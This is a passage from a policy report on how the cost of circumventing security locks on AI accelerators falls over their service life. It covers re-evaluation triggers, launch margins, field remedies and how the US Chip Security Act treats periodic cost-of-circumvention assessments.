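Eurosmart's case is weaker for accelerators than for passports, because its safeguards assume that the issuing authority can control how people use the product. A restriction on using an accelerator would depend on the owner it was meant to restrain. A law on governance mechanisms also has to choose between a test at sale and a test in use. A test at sale would miss any later fall in the cost of an attack, while a strict test in use could make a whole fleet illegal on the day someone publishes an attack.

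### A calendar date and named triggers

The table compares the intervals for the imaginary chip from the previous section, whose first break cost $2.0 million. It shows how far the cost falls between two evaluations without a step change, and the chance that a step change happens in that time. The last column gives the average delay before a calendar check would detect an unreported step change.

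| Time between evaluations | Steady fall in cost | Chance of a step change | Average delay in noticing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 21% | 15% | 9 months |
| 2 years | 27% | 19% | 1 year |
| 5 years | 53% | 41% | 2.5 years |

On these invented numbers, eighteen months looks like a sensible maximum interval between evaluations of an accelerator. It has a precedent in smartcard evaluation, and the steady decline in the cost to break the chip over that time is small compared with the other uncertainties. But nine months is a long time to be unaware of a cheap attack, so the schedule also needs triggers for earlier re-evaluation.

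| Trigger | What to redo |
|---|---|
| Someone breaks a sibling chip, or one that shares a security block or memory type | Try the method on the accelerator and recalculate both phases |
| A tool falls below €10,000 or €200,000, or outsiders can newly rent it | Recalculate the score and cost, without laboratory work |
| A new method appears, or an old one starts working on a finer process node | Test the affected attack route in the laboratory |
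| Confidential documents or firmware leak | Recalculate as if the information were public |
| The scoring table changes, or the effort of inventing an attack stops counting | Score the same attack under the old and new rules |
| The manufacturer changes the firmware or the chip | Check every attack route that the change affects |

The regulator should decide whether a trigger has occurred, with advice from a laboratory that the manufacturer doesn't choose. The manufacturer should have to report what it learns, since it will often hear first, but it has too much at stake to decide alone. Anyone else, including the researchers who find the attacks, should be able to report a possible trigger. Holders of EUCC certificates get at most 30 days to propose a remedy when a product doesn't conform to the rules, and a similar limit would suit the first recalculation.

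A recalculation could lower the published estimate immediately, with the new figure marked as provisional. Raising the estimate should wait for laboratory results, because baselines, like the $170,000 figure for the memory attack, seem to be too high more often than too low.

On the scheduled date, the laboratory should repeat the whole vulnerability analysis, including attacks that failed last time. For a smartcard built on an already certified chip, ENISA expects one to three person-months of testing at the highest grade. Three person-months at $100 an hour would cost about $48,000, and destroying five accelerators at $30,000 each would add $150,000. An accelerator will probably need more testing than a smartcard, but even several times this total would be small compared with the value of the chips that depend on the estimate.

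The laboratory also needs chips of the certified version to test. The EUCC requires certificate holders to keep a specimen of the certified product for at least five years after the certificate is withdrawn. One specimen is not enough for destructive tests, so a manufacturer should set aside a few dozen accelerators from the original production run, along with each firmware version. The chips could be difficult to buy once production has ended, and a chip from a later revision may not have the same weaknesses.

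If the date passes without a re-evaluation, the old figure should stay on record but no longer count as the current estimate. A regulator that needs a number in the meantime can use the projection for that year, including the chance of a step change, and label it as a projection.

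## Planning for an accelerator's years in service

The protection on an accelerator has to last until nobody wants to use the chip, which may be years after the first owner has replaced it. O'Gara and colleagues assume a lifetime of around three years, and Petrie's calculation uses five. Company accounts suggest a longer period. In annual reports from early 2025, Alphabet wrote its servers off over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon had just cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster.

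These periods cover servers of all kinds, and a depreciation schedule doesn't show when a company gets rid of a machine. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in November 2025 that customers had booked all its Nvidia A100s, a model from 2020. CoreWeave benefits if investors believe old chips keep their value, but there is other evidence of demand. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less-advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026. The best model it had a licence to sell there, the H200, is two generations behind the one it now sells elsewhere.

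Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, chips more than three years old would provide at most about 8% of the total, which is still a lot of computing for someone who can't legally buy new chips.

Smugglers serve buyers who can't easily replace a chip and so have good reason to run it until it fails. US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A US senator's office, quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, refers to at least eight Chinese networks with deals above $100 million each. Six years seems a reasonable service life to assume when planning a governance mechanism, and it is worth checking how much changes at eight.

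### What an old chip is worth to an attacker

As a chip ages, it gets cheaper to break, but unlocking it is also worth less. Suppose unlocking one new accelerator is worth $10,000 to a smuggler. In the projection used earlier, the first break costs $2.0 million at launch and $823,000 six years later if no step change occurs. If we ignore the cost of unlocking each further chip, a smuggler must unlock 200 chips at launch to recover the cost of the first break. The table shows the number needed at year 6.

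| Yearly fall in the value of unlocking | Value per chip at year 6 | Chips needed, no step change | Chips needed after one tenfold step change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,300 | 155 | 15 |
| 14% | $4,000 | 203 | 20 |
| 30% | $1,200 | 700 | 70 |

If a chip's value falls by 14% a year, it falls as fast as the cost of breaking the chip, and the smuggler's position hardly changes. If the value falls by 30% a year, the protection becomes more effective with age, unless the cost of an attack drops suddenly. To make up for a tenfold drop by year 6, on top of the gradual decline, the value would have to fall by about 41% a year.

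All these costs are small compared with the scale of real smuggling. At $30,000 a chip, a $100 million deal covers more than 3,300 accelerators, so a network of that size could profitably pay for the first break in every row. Even at launch, a first-break cost of $2.0 million would deter only small operators.

Resale value also depends on export rules. If a government allows the export of an older model, a smuggler gains almost nothing by unlocking it. If the government tightens the rules during a shortage, the resale value may go up.

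A chip's price doesn't measure the harm its user could do. Ansari stresses that better algorithms let developers reach the same AI capability with less computing each year. An accelerator's price might fall 30% in a year while the most capable model it can train or run keeps improving. A regulator who worries about dangerous models, and not only about lost export control, shouldn't count the falling price as extra safety.

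### The launch margin

Suppose a regulator wants the first break to cost at least $1 million in year 6, the end of the chip's service life. The projection puts the cost at launch at 2.43 times the cost in year 6, so the chip needs a cost-to-break of about $2.4 million at launch if the decline is smooth, and about $24 million if there is also one tenfold step change. The table repeats the calculation for other lifetimes, with the same 10% yearly chance of a step change.

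| Years in service | Launch cost, smooth decline only | Chance that this is enough | Launch cost, with room for one step change | Chance that this is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.6 million | 73% | $16 million | 97% |
| 5 | $2.1 million | 59% | $21 million | 92% |
| 6 | $2.4 million | 53% | $24 million | 89% |
| 8 | $3.2 million | 43% | $32 million | 81% |

Planning for eight years instead of three doubles the cost-to-break a chip needs at launch, while allowing for a step change in attack tools multiplies it by ten. Whether chips last five years or six therefore matters less than whether to allow for a step change. The years should be counted from when the designers finish the security circuit, not from when the chip goes on sale. If two years pass in between, a chip that serves for six years belongs in the eight-year row.

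#### Whether $24 million is affordable

The manufacturer's spending on design work, testing and silicon may be far less per chip than the $24 million the attacker pays. Petrie estimates that 10,000 security blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of a large accelerator. If that added 0.5% to a $30,000 price, each chip would cost $150 more. Ansari suspects that Petrie's 40,000 transistors per block are too few once designers add glitch detectors and defences against side-channel analysis. Five times as many transistors would raise the share of the area to 2.5%, which is noticeable but probably bearable.

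The $24 million figure is harder to prove than to pay for. The re-evaluation budgeted in the previous section cost about $200,000, and a laboratory that fails to break a chip for $200,000 has not shown that a break costs $24 million. Most of the difference would have to be supported by argument rather than testing, and Raspberry Pi's experience suggests that designers' arguments tend to be too optimistic.

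With several unrelated protections, the total cost to break them at launch could be smaller. Suppose an attacker has to defeat three, each costing about $2.4 million to break at launch, for a total of about $7.3 million. If each has an independent 10% chance per year of a step change, the chance that at least one is unaffected after six years is about 90%. That is as good as a single protection that costs $24 million to break, and a laboratory can test a $2.4 million claim more convincingly than a $24 million one.

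This calculation is weakest in assuming that the protections are unrelated, since a better microscope or a leaked layout file could help against all three at once. Petrie's suggestion partly avoids this problem by putting several kinds of security block on each chip, including some without a random number generator, some without public-key cryptography, and some with no cryptography at all. O'Gara and colleagues also propose protections that check one another, so that a researcher can't study them one at a time.

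#### Who should set the figure

The manufacturer has reason to choose a low minimum cost-to-break and a short service life, since both make its chip easier to approve. The regulator should therefore set at least three things: the lowest acceptable cost-to-break at the end of service, the number of years in service, and the size of the sudden drop in attack cost to allow for. A laboratory can then judge whether a design meets these requirements.

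The floor also depends on the attacker. One million dollars for the first break is a negligible expense for the $1 billion project that Petrie designs against, so for that attacker the floor should apply to the cost of each further chip. Keeping that cost at the project's budget of $100,000 per chip in year 6 would require about $243,000 per chip at launch, or $2.4 million with room for a step change. The 1,000-edit example, at $837,000 per chip, would meet only the lower requirement.

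### What can be done once the chips are in the field

A chip's cost-to-break estimate may eventually fall below the floor while thousands of the chips are still running. The table shows what the usual remedies can achieve.

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Mistakes in the licence-checking code, missing or badly timed checks | Start-up code in read-only memory, encryption circuits, unprotected registers |
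| Shorter licences | How long a stolen chip keeps working | A chip whose owner has bypassed the licence check |
| New keys | Damage from a copied or stolen key, if the chip accepts a replacement | Keys wired into the circuit |
| More frequent inspection | Ignorance of missing chips and opened packages | The weakness itself, and attacks that leave no mark |
| Limits on where chips may go | The exposure of chips that have not yet moved | Chips that smugglers already have |
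| Early retirement | Everything, if somebody destroys the chip | Chips whose owners refuse to give them up |

An owner who wants to escape a licence will not voluntarily install a firmware security update. The licensing authority could refuse a new licence to any chip with old firmware, but only if the designers gave the chip a trustworthy way to report its version. No update can change an algorithm built into the circuits, as Intel's memory encryption is, and Ansari notes that this is a problem if experts stop trusting the algorithm.

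Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection. An authority could shorten them when the cost-to-break estimate falls, though this would cause more accidental shutdowns. In one of Petrie's variants, each licence also permanently burns one bit of write-once memory, and 2,000 bits are enough for daily licences over about five and a half years. If the authority switched to two licences a day after year 3, the memory would run out about four years and three months into the chip's service, and honest owners would lose their chips early.

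Petrie wires the public keys into the circuit so that nobody can alter them by mistake or on purpose, but this also makes them impossible to replace. A thief who obtained the matching private key could issue valid licences for every chip that relies on it, for as long as those chips work. Petrie therefore proposes requiring several parties to sign each licence and giving each batch of chips different keys. With a million chips in 20 batches, one theft would expose 50,000 of them. The authority has to make that choice before manufacture.

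A copied attestation key is easier to deal with. If someone notices the copy, the server that checks the chip's signed statements can reject the key without any change to the chip.

Ansari considers physical inspection deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspection makes up for a weaker chip by raising the risk that tampering is discovered. Inspectors can spot a missing accelerator or an opened package, but an attack that uses a brief voltage pulse may leave no trace. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows the inspection date can hide the evidence, so visits need to be random or at very short notice.

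Whistleblowers can also help, and what they know does not depend on the chip. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that in May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay them 10% to 30% of the fines collected for chip smuggling.

A government can ban further transfers of a chip model whose protection has weakened, or direct them to countries that admit inspectors. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes a bill that would require exporters to get a licence for chips above one power threshold and bar them from selling chips above a higher threshold to countries of concern. A rule based on a chip's power ignores how easily its owner could break its lock. A regulator could add the current cost-to-break as a separate test, so that a powerful chip with failing protection could no longer be exported to risky destinations.

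The only way to get rid of flawed silicon is to retire the chips, and somebody has to pay for that. If a $30,000 chip loses 30% of its value each year, 10,000 of them are still worth about $72 million after four years. An authority could avoid paying by withholding licences, but this would shut down only the chips whose owners had not broken their security. Selling the retired chips second-hand would put the least secure models in the hands of unknown buyers.

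A seventh option is to add external protection. O'Gara and colleagues highly value mechanisms that operators can retrofit to existing accelerators, and describe enclosures that sense an intrusion and erase the keys. Such an enclosure would have to let out a great deal of heat, allow for repairs and avoid false alarms. If each chip had its own enclosure, and each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have almost three false alarms a day.

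### How three governance proposals treat time

#### Planned obsolescence

O'Gara and colleagues treat the short life of accelerators as a defence, because attackers have less time to find a weakness and must start again if manufacturers fix known flaws in each new generation. They add that a wide variety of chip designs would limit each successful attack to a fraction of all chips.

The argument works best for honest owners who replace their chips on schedule, and is weaker for the second-hand and smuggled chips described above, which stay in use after the manufacturer has moved on to newer ones. Attackers also usually build on earlier work. The memory attacks of 2025 reached DDR5 servers soon after DDR4 ones, and a weakness in an antifuse block affects every product that shares the block. Petrie adds that new accelerators take years to replace old ones, so a fix in the newest generation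 leaves most of the older fleet exposed for a while.

O'Gara and colleagues want governments to review hardware mechanisms and the rules around them at least once a year. Their reasons are broader than the cost of attack, such as the possibility that people will train dangerous models on consumer devices. An annual review would still be a good time to update a cost-to-break estimate.

#### A design that wears out

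Petrie's figure of five years appears in several calculations, and the end date is critical in the one for the security block without cryptography. This block stores 10,000 secret bits, and the licensing authority keeps a copy. For each licence, the block asks for 50 bits at randomly chosen positions, and the authority supplies them. The owner can record every answer, so each licence reveals part of the secret.

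Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years, which covers monthly renewal and some restarts. In the worst case, these reveal 5,000 bits, or half the secret. An attacker who wants to forge the next licence then knows about 25 of its 50 bits and has to guess the rest. That takes about 2^25 guesses, or roughly a year at one second per guess.

The table applies the same calculation to a chip that stays in service for longer or shorter than planned, assuming 20 licences a year.

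| Years in service | Secret bits revealed, at worst | Bits left to guess | Time to forge a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,000 | 30 | 34 years |
| 5 | 5,000 | 25 | 1 year |
| 6 | 6,000 | 20 | 12 days |
| 7 | 7,000 | 15 | 9 hours |

Each extra year of service divides the estimated attack time by 32, even without any new tool or published method. A designer could avoid this cheaply before manufacture by using 20,000 secret bits instead of 10,000, and the attack time at year 7 would still be about 190 years. After manufacture, the authority can only issue fewer and longer licences, whereas it would want to issue more and shorter ones if other parts of the estimate were falling.

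The averages also overstate the design's security. Because the positions are random, some requests are easier than others. When half the secret is known, about one request in 2,000 leaves 13 or fewer bits to guess, which takes a few hours at most. The one-year figure therefore holds only if the chip stops its owner from discarding requests until an easy one comes up. These blocks would be one of several kinds on each chip, so their failure alone would not unlock the chip, but it would remove one of the protections that the launch margin depends on.

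#### Dearer than compliance, or detectable

Ansari argues that tamper resistance doesn't have to be perfect. For commercial evaders and well-funded private groups, breaking the chip only has to cost more than obeying the rules. For states, an attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites.

This standard is more practical than asking for an unbreakable chip, and it gives the regulator something to measure. But both quantities it compares change, so somebody has to repeat the comparison every year. Suppose an owner has 1,000 of the imaginary accelerators, and compliance costs $300 per chip per year in fees and lost flexibility. Six years of compliance cost $1.8 million, slightly less than the $2.0 million for a first break, so the owner should comply. At year 4, the remaining two years of compliance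 cost $600,000 and a break costs $1.09 million, so complying is still cheaper.

A sudden tenfold drop in attack costs in year 4 would cut the cost of the break to $109,000, making it cheaper than compliance. A rule that doubled the cost of compliance to $600 per chip would have the same effect, because two years of compliance would then cost $1.2 million. A regulator who tracked only attack costs would miss the second case, since neither the chip nor the attack tools would have changed.

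The evidence standard can also go out of date. Editing a circuit with an ion beam requires opening the package, which an inspector can see, but the software-only attack on AMD's Milan processors described earlier does not. Reviewers should check each year whether the cheapest known attack still leaves a trace and whether anyone is looking for it.

Ansari also notes that a mechanism takes years to come into use. Published estimates put development at 18 months to four years, with four more years until enough chips have the mechanism. One begun in 2027 would become widespread between 2032 and 2035. In that time, the few companies that now make advanced chips may lose their dominance, and governments would then lose their means of making manufacturers include the mechanism.

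### What US law would require

The US bill closest to this subject, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to secure advanced AI chips with a mechanism that helps show whether anyone has diverted them to countries such as China. As of 4 December 2026 it was not law. Eastland reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with few changes and expected to release the final text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

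The most recent official text available, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), requires periodic reassessment for a limited time. Representative Bill Huizenga offered the amendment in June. The table compares it with his original bill, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| First mechanism required | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
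| First estimate of the cost of circumvention | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Later assessments | Yearly from year 2 to year 5, covering new mechanisms | Yearly from year 2 to year 5, with a new cost estimate each time |
| Stronger mechanisms | The Commerce Secretary must require those found appropriate, within 2 years of the assessment | The Secretary may require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

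Rehman criticises the longer deadlines and notes that stronger mechanisms might not arrive until four years after the law takes effect. But the June text has an advantage for someone who needs a current cost-to-break estimate, because it makes the cost of circumvention part of every yearly assessment, while the original required it only once.

If the bill became law in December 2026 with these dates, the four assessments would be due by the end of 2028, 2029, 2030 and 2031. An accelerator sold in 2030 and used for six years would have no scheduled assessment in its last five years. The simplest improvement would be to continue the assessments until the last covered model leaves service.

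The required estimate also differs from the one in this report. It covers the expected cost of tampering "at-scale", which fits an attacker who wants thousands of chips but leaves out the cost of a first break. It applies to the methods the Secretary examines, which may not be the ones on chips already abroad. The text sets no minimum cost and doesn't require the Secretary to state the assumptions behind the estimate. The Secretary may also put part of the required report in a classified annex, so outside researchers might never be able to check the estimate.

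Stronger mechanisms would apply when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A resale abroad could bring an old chip under the new rules, but a chip that stayed with its first foreign owner would keep its old protection. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States. The Secretary could vary the requirements by region and customer, which would allow a higher launch margin where the risk of diversion is greater.

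The mechanisms in the text are mostly easier to change than silicon. They include on-site audits, signed statements from trusted companies, and location checks that use software or firmware. The text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, so it would not lead directly to a lock like Petrie's. Nvidia has already moved toward software. Eastland reports that it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install a program that can track the chips' location for US government audits. Nvidia can update such a program every month, but the checks still depend on keys stored in the chip, which, like any other secret in silicon, become cheaper to extract as attack tools get cheaper.

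Money may limit how thorough the assessments are. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, expected the committee's version of the bill to require ten more staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Their pay would total $12 million from 2026 to 2031, and they would also write regulations, process licences and look for unlicensed exporters. Laboratory work would cost extra. At the earlier figure of about $200,000 per re-evaluation, testing five accelerator models in each of the four assessments would cost about $4 million, equal to a third of the staff budget.
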